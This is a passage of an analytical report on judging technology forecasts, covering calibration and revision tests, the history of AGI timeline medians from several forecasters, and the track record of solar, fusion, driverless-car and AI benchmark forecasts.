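A forecaster can pass the sign test even if her distributions are badly wrong. Suppose that out of 100 technologies, 25 arrive before her 10th percentile, 25 between her 10th percentile and her median, 25 between her median and her 90th percentile, and 25 after her 90th percentile. Half arrive before her median and half after, so she passes, but she was far too confident in both directions because her 80 per cent intervals contain only half the outcomes.

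A forecaster can find errors like this by comparing, for each percentile, the share of arrivals that came before it with the share she expected. If 10 per cent of arrivals came before her 10th percentiles but 30 per cent came after her 90th, she judged the early dates well but made the late tail too short.

The *probability integral transform* checks every percentile at once. For each technology that has arrived, the forecaster looks up the chance she had given of arrival by that date. If Alexander's AGI arrives at the end of 2027, its value is 0.25, and if it arrives at the end of 2045, the value is 0.75. A calibrated forecaster's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because an event to which she gave a chance of $p$ should happen a fraction $p$ of the time:

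$$P(F(T) \le p) = p$$

where $T$ is the arrival date and $F(t)$ is the chance she had given of arrival by date $t$. Too many values near 1 mean that technologies are arriving later than she expected, and too many near 0 mean they are arriving earlier. If the values pile up at both ends, her distributions are too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, they are too wide.

This makes forecasts with very different timescales comparable. A battery that arrives two years after a sharp forecast's median may have a value of 0.95, while a fusion plant that arrives ten years after a vague forecast's median may have a value of 0.6. A technology that has not arrived has no exact value yet, but she knows that it will be higher than the probability she gave for arrival by today. Leaving such technologies out would make her forecasts look too late, as it would in the sign test.

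Errors can also cancel between groups of forecasts. Suppose 15 of a forecaster's 20 short-range medians were too early and 15 of her 20 long-range medians were too late. Half of all 40 were too early, but neither group is balanced, so she should repeat the tests separately for short-range and long-range forecasts.

### Mean, median or mode?

All these tests assume that a forecaster who gives a single date means her median. Many surveys don't specify whether to give the median, mean or mode, so the people who use the answers have to guess. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) presents a method for inferring which one forecasters gave from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

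The test depends on whether the forecasts are means, medians or modes. If they are means, the errors should average zero. If they are medians, as many outcomes should fall above the forecast as below it. In both cases, nothing the forecaster knew at the time, including the forecast itself, should predict the errors. Modes are harder to test because no scoring rule always gives the best expected score to the exact mode of a continuous quantity. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead test whether outcomes are concentrated in a narrow window around the forecasts, and they narrow the window as the data grow.

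They applied this to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people what they expect to earn in four months. They had 3,916 forecasts from 2,628 people, along with what those people later earned. The table shows p-values, where a low value is evidence against that interpretation of the forecasts.

| What the test checks | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overall | 0.008 | 0.401 | 0.737 |
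| Errors overall, and whether they vary with the forecast | 0.014 | Below 0.001 | 0.768 |

On the simple test, the answers could have been medians. When Dimitriadis and colleagues also checked whether people with high and low forecasts erred in different ways, only the mode still fit the answers, so people seem to have given their most likely income. The researchers also tried reading the answers as some other fixed percentile. The best fit was between the 61st and 64th, which would suggest optimism, but this interpretation failed the test as well.

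The result does not hold for low earners under 40. No interpretation fitted their forecasts, and they seem to have made real errors. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US economic growth were consistent with means but not with medians or modes. When a distribution is symmetric, the mean, median and mode coincide, so the method cannot tell them apart.

The evidence for the mode is also weaker than it appears from the p-values, because estimates of a mode improve slowly with more data. Halving the error takes about four times as much data for a median and about eleven times as much for a mode. In simulations, the mode test worked reasonably well with 500 or more forecasts. Few people who forecast arrival dates will ever have that many outcomes, so asking them what they mean by a date is easier.

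Confusing the mode with the median makes a forecaster of arrival dates look too optimistic. The invented technology in the report's first table was most likely to arrive in year 2, but had a 70 per cent chance of arriving later. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes many forecasts like this, reports "year 2" each time, and her readers take it as a median, about 70 per cent of the technologies will seem to arrive late. After 47 independent forecasts, her readers will probably conclude that she is biased. Alexander's 2031 would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 25 per cent probability between his first two percentiles is spread evenly, he sees about a 61 per cent chance that AGI arrives after 2031.

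This forecaster's distributions were right to begin with, so adding time to all of them would make her forecasts worse. If she kept a record of them, she can apply the probability integral transform and will find the values evenly spread. She only needs to report her median, year 4, instead of year 2.

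## Is a forecast unbalanced if it keeps moving in one direction?

A forecaster who has moved her median date later every year for five years looks biased. If she could have predicted those revisions, it seems she should have included them in her first forecast. Investors reason about share prices in the same way. If everyone knew that a share would cost more next month, they would buy it now and the price would rise today.

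Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds a strong version of this view. In a Facebook post, he complained that other people update their beliefs slowly in predictable directions instead of following "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He also wondered what was wrong with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes the post and argues that steady movement in one direction usually isn't a sign of error.

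### The rule about averages

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability $p_t$ today and will give it $p_{t+1}$ tomorrow, once she has seen more evidence. If she uses evidence properly, then

$$E[p_{t+1}] = p_t$$

Today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a *martingale*. If the average were higher than today's probability, she would already have reason to raise today's probability.

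The rule does not require a rise to be as likely as a fall. An 80 per cent forecast can rise to 84 per cent five times in six and fall to 60 per cent once in six, because

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 84 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 60 = 80$$

The forecast usually rises, so anyone betting on the direction of its next change would usually win. But the forecaster cannot improve the forecast by raising it early, because the rare fall is five times as large as the usual rise.

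Lewis expects this pattern whenever a forecaster leans one way and expects to learn more. In his example, someone in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60 per cent chance of re-election as French president. If Macron will probably win, the next poll will probably look good for him too. A good poll might raise the forecast to 63 per cent, and a bad one might lower it to 54. If good polls are twice as likely as bad ones, these figures average 60. A good poll still raises the forecast because the forecaster had thought it likely but not certain.

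Forecasts for questions with a deadline drift even more reliably. If a technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, it has a 65 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. If it hasn't arrived after one year, the chance of it arriving in the remaining nine is 61 per cent. After five years without it, the chance is 41 per cent. Each year until it arrives, there is a 90 per cent chance that the forecaster will lower her figure and a 10 per cent chance that she will raise it to 100. She is right to keep lowering it, because the less likely rise is large enough to offset the more likely fall.

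People who act on Yudkowsky's complaint by moving ahead of the consensus can look like better forecasters than they are. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus gives 90 per cent, the correct probability, and a rival gives 99 per cent. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the consensus drifts towards the rival's number, which makes her look prescient. But her Brier score, a standard penalty based on squared errors, is 0.196 against 0.180 for the consensus, so she is the worse forecaster.

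### A date that slips every year

Even the rule about averages need not hold for a median date. Suppose a technology has a constant hazard rate and a median ten years away, which means a 6.7 per cent chance of arrival each year. If a year passes without it, the yearly chance is unchanged, so the median is still ten years away and the date has slipped from year 10 to year 11. After another such year it slips to year 12.

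The forecaster can see this coming. There is a 93.3 per cent chance that her median next year will be year 11, and a 6.7 per cent chance that the technology will have arrived, about halfway through the year on average. Her expected date next year is therefore

$$0.933 \times 11 + 0.067 \times 0.5 \approx 10.3$$

The forecaster expects to move her median date later, both usually and on average, but she has no reason to move it now. Year 10.3, the average of next year's possible medians, would be wrong as a median today because the technology has a better than even chance of arriving by then. Her mean date does equal the average of its possible values next year, even though it also usually moves later. It is 14.4 years from today, and next year it has a 93% chance of being 15.4 and a 7% chance of being 0.5, which average 14.4 when weighted by their probabilities.

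How fast a median should slip depends on the shape of the distribution. If a forecaster's dates follow a bell curve centred on year 10 with a standard deviation of three years, five years without an arrival should move her median by only about two months, because she thought an arrival that early was unlikely. The median slips much further when the hazard falls over time. The invented technology in the report's first table had its median at the end of year 4, but if those four years pass without an arrival, the median moves to the end of year 10. The median wait has then grown from four years to six, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

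### "Always ten years away"

With a constant hazard and a ten-year median, a faultless forecaster would say every year that a technology is ten years away, until it arrived. People often mock such a technology by saying that it is ten years away and always will be. The chance that it has still not arrived after $n$ years is $2^{-n/10}$, which is one in eight after thirty years and about one in twenty after 43. People also make the joke only about technologies that have not arrived. Of forty technologies with faultless ten-year forecasts, about five would still be missing after thirty years.

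Few forecasters know the hazard rate, though, and those who don't should treat a long wait as evidence that the rate is slow, as Davidson did for AGI. For example, a forecaster might think the technology is equally likely to have a fast rate, with a median wait of 5 years, or a slow rate, with a median wait of 20 years.

| Years passed without an arrival | Median wait from then on, hazard known | Median wait from then on, fast or slow hazard |
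|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 9 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 14 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 17 years |
| 30 | 10 years | 19 years |

If this forecaster still says "nine years" after three decades, her predicted date has slipped too little, unless there has been progress that offsets the long wait, such as prototypes that have come steadily closer to working. Without such progress, her unchanged estimate suggests that she isn't learning from the delay.

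### Expecting to change one's mind

The rule about averages does exclude some things, and a forecaster can apply it to her own forecasts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked for Open Philanthropy, explores this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He discusses the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, but the reasoning applies to any probability, including the chance that a technology arrives by a given year.

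One consequence is that a forecaster should give at most a $1/x$ chance that her probability will ever rise to $x$ times its current value. If she thought it more likely than not to double, the average of her possible future probabilities would be higher than today's, even if it fell to zero in all the other cases. So someone who gives 1 per cent today should be at least 90 per cent sure that her probability will never reach 10 per cent.

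Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that some technology will arrive by 2035. She also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a demonstration that would raise her forecast to 40 per cent. Her forecast today should then be at least 24 per cent (0.6 × 40 per cent).

Carlsmith thinks people often break this rule over AI, because a future system seems abstract until they meet it. They expect the next model to be impressive, and when it is exactly as impressive as they expected, they become much more worried anyway. He includes himself among these people. In 2021 he published a 5 per cent estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2070, alongside a 65 per cent chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied that if he faced such systems, he would put the risk at only about 8 per cent. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than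 doubled the 5 per cent estimate.

Carlsmith says that, as a general guide, people should expect to move towards what they already believe, so a sceptic who keeps growing less sceptical should treat that as a warning. He allows exceptions, and credits one to the researcher Katja Grace. In her example, you are in a boat, with an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your overall risk is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. Most likely you will see no sign and your risk will rise to 10 per cent, even though you expect to survive. If your estimate at the one-mile mark is 50 per cent instead, either you have learned something else or your earlier figure was wrong.

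In the second case, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number. A forecaster who holds back a justified revision because it would make her old forecast look foolish adds more errors to the first.

### What the revisions themselves can show

Economists have looked for this kind of sluggishness in published forecasts. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether past revisions predict later ones. The test needs repeated forecasts of the same quantity, such as the oil price in a particular year. If forecasters are using all the information they have, a cut in January doesn't help predict whether they will cut again in July. If they absorb bad news gradually, one cut tends to follow another. Nordhaus explained in a 1985 working paper of the same name that earlier researchers had mostly compared forecasts of different events, and that following a single event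 can give a more powerful test.

Nordhaus applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions, so these forecasters mostly revised their forecasts too slowly. Some of the tests may have covered the same events, which would make the evidence weaker than 50 out of 51 suggests, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation.

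The test suits forecasts of a mean but can mislead when applied to median arrival dates, particularly for technologies that have not arrived. In the constant-hazard example, the median date slips by a year every year until the technology appears. A record that stops before then omits the one big revision in the other direction, so even a forecaster who made no mistakes would look much too slow to update.

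Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, which a journal published in 2021, developed a test for probabilities. They measure *movement* by squaring each change in a forecaster's probability and adding up the squares. They measure *uncertainty* as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. The rule about averages then implies that

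$$E\left[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_t(1-p_t) - E\left[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\right]$$

so on average a forecaster's movement should equal the fall in her uncertainty. In the 80 per cent example both sides come to 0.008. If a forecast starts at 50 per cent and ends when everyone knows the answer, its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to nothing, and its expected movement is 0.25 whatever the news along the way.

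A single forecast's history can show too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational forecaster starts at 50 per cent, the squared changes in the forecast, with probabilities expressed from 0 to 1, have at most a 5 per cent chance of adding up to more than 2.69. Seventeen swings between 30 and 70 per cent would exceed that total, although no single swing is very surprising.

A single forecast cannot reveal too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. If he has an even chance of getting through a hundred-day campaign without one, his chance of winning rises slightly each day he avoids a gaffe, from 50 per cent to 100. The total movement is about 0.0026, roughly a hundredth of the average the rule predicts, yet half of all rational forecasts for such campaigns would look like this. The smooth,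 one-way drift that annoys Yudkowsky therefore isn't enough by itself to show that a forecaster is irrational. Even across 20 forecasts starting at 50 per cent, Augenblick and Rabin's general bounds are too loose to detect too little movement. With 200, the expected total is 50, and a total under 14.6 would be suspicious.

When the researchers applied a sharper version of the test to real data, they found that human forecasters changed their probabilities too much rather than too little. More than three thousand people had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and their probabilities moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. An algorithm that estimates each team's chances during baseball games moved slightly too little. On Betfair, a betting exchange, price movement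 nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

Nordhaus's forecasters changed their minds too slowly, while the geopolitical forecasters, who were doing different work, changed theirs too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, they found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A technology forecaster might therefore overreact to every product launch and still be slow to accept that the whole trend has changed.

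### The medians of three AI forecasters

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left unusually full records of their median dates for AGI. The AI Futures Project collected these records in January 2026. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
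| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The apparent 43-year fall in Kokotajlo's median between 2018 and 2022 relies on shaky early figures. The project inferred the first two medians from the 30 and then 40 per cent chances he gave for human-level AI by 2040. His figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which need not coincide with AGI, and his 2023 forecast was for the automation of 99 per cent of remote jobs. Forty of the 43 years of decline came before 2021, between answers to differently worded questions.

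After that, his dates stayed within about four years of one another. Between November 2020 and January 2026, his median moved only from 2030 to the end of 2030. That date was nearly ten years away at the start of the period and five at the end, so "always ten years away" describes him poorly. His median has since moved earlier again. In November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

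Lifland's record looks more like a slow correction. His median fell from 2060 to 2031, moving earlier at every recorded revision, then rose to 2035. The passing of time cannot explain the fall, since years without an arrival push a median later. He had to be learning something, and his notes give some reasons. In 2021 he was discounting short forecasts because he thought people drawn to AI and AI safety tend to be those who expect it soon. Then AI systems beat his expectations on several tests, he spent time with people who had earlier dates, and his own group's model gave an earlier date than he had expected. He no longer remembers exactly why he made two of the revisions.

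A run of earlier dates is not enough to show that Lifland updated too slowly, because a long late tail makes such runs likely. Suppose a technology is either 10 years away, with a probability of 70 per cent, or 60 years away. The mean is 25 years. If evidence gradually shows which is right, the mean will most likely fall towards 10 but may climb towards 60. Lewis gives the similar case of a new start-up, whose expected value will probably fall gradually towards zero but may occasionally rise sharply. Lifland's record is what one would expect if he began with a sensible, lopsided distribution and the faster possibilities then became more likely, or if he kept underestimating the evidence.

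Ege Erdil's median has moved earlier too. It was about 2063 in the 2023 dialogue that Habryka arranged, 2045 by 2025, as Ord notes in the essay for Forethought, and 2040 by November 2026. The milestone was 99 per cent of remote jobs in 2023, but on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 Erdil meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely, and the 2040 date is for "full automation". The later definitions are harder to satisfy, or at least no easier, so on a fixed definition the median probably moved earlier by more than these dates show.

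Between 2023 and early 2026, Erdil's dates for AGI moved earlier while Kokotajlo's moved later, although both were watching the same events. The same progress can seem slow to someone who expected AGI in 2027 and fast to someone who expected it in the 2060s.

The three records are also not independent. The forecasters share news, colleagues and arguments, so their records are closer to one record than to three. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how many experts' dates moved later during 2025 and then moved back within months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also work together and influence each other. For instance, an argument that Lifland was developing helped move Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2028.

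Augenblick and Rabin's test can't answer the question either. They suggest using the sharper version only when the total movement is at least 3, which takes about a dozen resolved questions that started at 50 per cent. None of these three forecasts has resolved. They also prove that any series of expected values, however volatile, could be normal for some rational forecaster if her uncertainty is unknown. A series of medians alone has the same weakness. A two-year revision is a small change for someone whose 80 per cent interval covers more than two decades, as Kokotajlo's did in early 2026, but a large one for someone whose interval covers three years.

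A single surprising result can be more informative than years of drifting medians, if the forecaster gave it a probability beforehand. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI had already sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of such a large speedup by then below 4 per cent. METR's figures are rough, and a model that predicts many things will get some of them badly wrong by chance. Still, the result is direct evidence that the model underestimates the pace of progress, and the group began looking for errors in it.

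Forecasters could make their records much easier to judge by repeatedly giving the chance of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035, in answer to an identically worded question, instead of reporting only a median. Yudkowsky wondered whether Metaculus would give saner answers if it were asked what its own forecast would be in three years. The median date it expects to give then may reasonably differ from today's, but the chance it expects to give for a fixed year should not. If a forecaster says 40 per cent for 2035 but expects, on average, to say 50 next year, she should say 50 now.

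## Which way have past technology forecasts missed?

The direction of past misses depends mostly on what people were forecasting. Forecasters of solar panel prices have usually been too pessimistic, while people who named a year for driverless cars have usually been too optimistic. Price and date forecasts are closely related, because a price that falls faster than forecast reaches any given level early. A forecaster who wants to correct her median therefore needs the record of past forecasts of the same kind of quantity.

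### Costs

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested cost forecasts against yearly records for 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead by extending the average rate of improvement over the previous five years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

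Their random-walk model, described earlier, also gives the size of error to expect. If the yearly shocks to the logarithm of the cost have a standard deviation of $K$, a forecast made $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ years of data has an error with variance

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it grows faster because a wrong slope moves the forecast further from the true trend every year. With five years of data, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty. If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, the ten-year error would be only about three times the one-year error.

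Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. On the line Farmer and Lafond fitted to their data, a typical shock equals about a year of progress, whether costs fall by 5 per cent a year or by 40. A ten-year forecast from a five-year trend would then typically miss by four to six years of progress in either direction. The actual errors were larger, with squares about double what the formula gives. Farmer and Lafond explained this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

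Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Longer forecasts slightly overestimated it, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" may undercount disappointments because of how it selected technologies. It started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster partway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop.

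Their own forecast for solar modules is now old enough for a rough check. They started from a 2013 price of 82 cents a watt and a decline of about 10 per cent a year. Their formula gives a median for 2026 of about 22 cents in 2013 money, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a price between 9 and 53 cents. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives an average of €0.114 a watt for a common type of module in Europe in September and a median of $0.385 in the United States in October, shortly before new American import restrictions. Adjusted for inflation since 2013, the European price is near the bottom of the forecast range, which makes the forecast too pessimistic for buyers there. The American price is a little above the median, so the forecast was slightly too optimistic for the United States.

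Experts have forecast less accurately than simple trend models, at least in energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' probabilistic cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from models. Some models used Moore's law, in which costs fall at a steady rate over time, and others used Wright's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The researchers checked forecasts from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were usually closer.

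Both methods were mostly too pessimistic. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC that quotes the researchers, reports that the median forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. This is limited evidence of bias, because even if the medians were balanced and the outcomes independent, six results would split 5–1 or more unevenly 22 per cent of the time. The outcomes were also not independent, since the same policies and the same decade affected all six. Meng and colleagues attribute the pessimism largely to changes across the whole energy sector. Laura Diaz Anadon, the senior author, warned that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies.

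Agreement between the methods adds little evidence either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Moore's and Wright's laws on the same technologies. In the vast majority of cases, their errors were in the same direction and of similar size, so when both are too pessimistic about solar panels, that should count as little more than one miss.

Experts have sometimes been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. One likely reason is that nuclear power stations, unlike mass-produced solar panels, are large construction projects, which usually have delays and overruns. Meng and colleagues found a similar divide in forecasts for 2030, where the models gave lower costs than the experts for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less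 modular ones.

Experts may also avoid forecasting steep cost declines for social reasons. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 per cent fall in ten years, even though solar had achieved one. One way around this is to ask experts about the technology itself instead of its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked specialists how complex a technology's components are and how much customising they need, then used the answers to estimate a likely rate of cost decline. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. But they already knew how those three had turned out, so it remains to be seen how well the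 method predicts costs that are not yet known.

### Official solar forecasts

The best-known series of one-sided misses is in forecasts of the world's solar capacity, which were repeatedly too low. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, forecast 294 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level by 2016, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. By the end of 2025, five years before the forecast's target date, capacity had reached about 2,800 gigawatts, according to IEA figures in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). That is more than nine times the forecast. The agency had repeatedly assumed that yearly installations would level off.

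The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has made some forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. The Breakthrough Institute compared its past outlooks with solar's actual share of US electricity, which reached 1.3 per cent in 2016.

| Year of outlook | Forecast share of US electricity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Nearly 0.7% by 2010 | Reached about four years late |
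| 2000 | About 0.02% by 2020 | Passed many times over by 2016 |
| 2010 | 0.03% by 2035 | Passed many times over by 2016 |
| 2015 | 1.1% by 2040 | Passed in 2016 |

The agency gave two reasons for its later errors. It had not foreseen how far Chinese manufacturers would cut the price of solar cells, and it had assumed that existing policies would stay as written, with tax credits expiring on schedule. The policy assumption made these forecasts conditional, like the AI forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown. Congress kept renewing the credits, so the condition was not met, and the comparison may understate how well the outlooks predicted what would have happened under existing policies.

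Private analysts, who had no such rule, also made forecasts that were too low. pv magazine reports that early-year forecasts by BloombergNEF, an energy research company, had averaged about 10 per cent below the capacity built.

Forecasts for 2026 were too high instead of too low. In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected the world to install 649 gigawatts of solar power in 2026, slightly less than the 655 gigawatts of 2025. It cut this to 584 in October 2026 and to 556 at the end of November. The forecast for China alone fell by more than the global forecast. Producers there now have to sell solar power at market prices, which collapse around midday in provinces that already have a lot of it. Joule Post quotes the company's analysts as writing that forecasts proved too optimistic in 2026, after nearly two decades of serious underestimates. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports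 that the IEA expects a similar fall in new solar capacity, from 634 to 547 gigawatts, which would be the first in more than ten years.

The IEA, whose forecasts have often been mocked, had anticipated some of this. In October 2025, pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* reported that the agency expected yearly solar installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, partly because of China.

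Some critics of the IEA's solar forecasts may now be further off than the IEA. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, three energy researchers who favour a fully renewable system, reviewed every edition of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. They wrote in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but that it had badly underestimated solar. To show that it was still too cautious, they cited a 2022 scenario in which yearly solar installations peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, and said the market could reach 1,000 gigawatts a year between 2025 and 2030. According to Øvrebø, BloombergNEF now expects 658 gigawatts in 2030 and the IEA expects 632.

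### Arrival and adoption dates

Forecasts of when a technology will arrive, or when the public will be able to use it, have often been too early. In 2006, seven partners signed the agreement to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France that will not supply electricity, and planned to switch it on in 2016. By 2016 the date had moved to 2025, and in 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034, which is 28 years after the agreement.

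A 1976 fusion forecast shows why grading can be hard. US government planners projected a demonstration power plant between 1990 and about 2005, depending on the budget, and thought the lowest budget might never produce one. Actual spending soon fell below that level. The planners had more or less predicted what would happen without the money, though people remember their dates as failures.

Driverless cars have a similar reputation. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years later. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in 2025, in a small area of Austin and with an employee in each car. Brin's five-year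 forecast was too short by a factor of 1.6. Musk's forecast, which specified a huge fleet as well as a date, missed by much more.

The forecasts above come from people with something to build or sell, but outsiders' forecasts have also been too early. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. When Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002, fewer than half of the forecasts had proved good and timely, compared with about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed the difference to steady, long-lasting trends in the underlying components. This fits Farmer and Lafond's result quite well. Forecasts that continue a measured trend show little bias over ten years, while forecasts of finished products, which also depend on engineering, regulators and customers, tend to be too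 early.

A technology's cost can fall faster than forecast while its adoption grows more slowly than forecast. Quartz made this point about renewable energy in 2021, when prices had fallen more than experts forecast but politics and established energy companies were holding back construction.

### One year of AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts are recent and specific enough to grade. In its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the year-end values of several measures of AI. Epoch AI published the results for five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

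| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The results beat the median forecast on four of the five, but this is weak evidence that people underestimate AI. If the medians were balanced, five independent results would split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5 per cent of the time. Even a 5–0 split would happen 6 per cent of the time, so five results can never pass the usual 5 per cent standard of a sign test. These five are also not independent, as noted earlier. With an average correlation of 0.2, they are worth fewer than three independent results, and with a correlation of 0.5, fewer than two.

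Two of the four wins were close to ties. On RE-Bench, the final score came from one Google model tested on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks rival models might have scored higher. The FrontierMath forecast was within a percentage point of the result. The largest miss, on Cybench, was partly due to a starting figure that was too low, rather than to people's expectations of progress. The organisers had told respondents that the best score so far was 35 per cent, but according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a US government institute had already measured 45 per cent.

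The errors were much bigger for revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Here too the respondents started from an outdated figure, $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the gap. The rest is due to revenue growing faster than they forecast, by 4.8-fold in a year.

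Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did, up from roughly 0.4. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. They put the chances of increases in two other risk ratings at 60 and 65 per cent, and both increases happened.

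The respondents were not typical forecasters. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, their forecasts were roughly right on benchmarks, far too low on revenue and far too high on public concern. Respondents who expected human-level machines later did not do significantly better or worse on the benchmarks than those who expected them earlier.

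A median can also be balanced while the range around it is much too narrow. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90 per cent confidence intervals on thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One was about the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The readers' intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer would fall within more than half of them. A calibrated group could have bad luck on one question, but Carlini found the same overconfidence on all thirty, more than two years before most of the answers were due. It affected readers who expected rapid change as well as those who expected almost none. Carlini could therefore say that many readers would be wrong before knowing whether AI would progress faster or slower than they expected.

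### Eighteen months of surprises

Later results lean more clearly toward underestimation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Many come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions).

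| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
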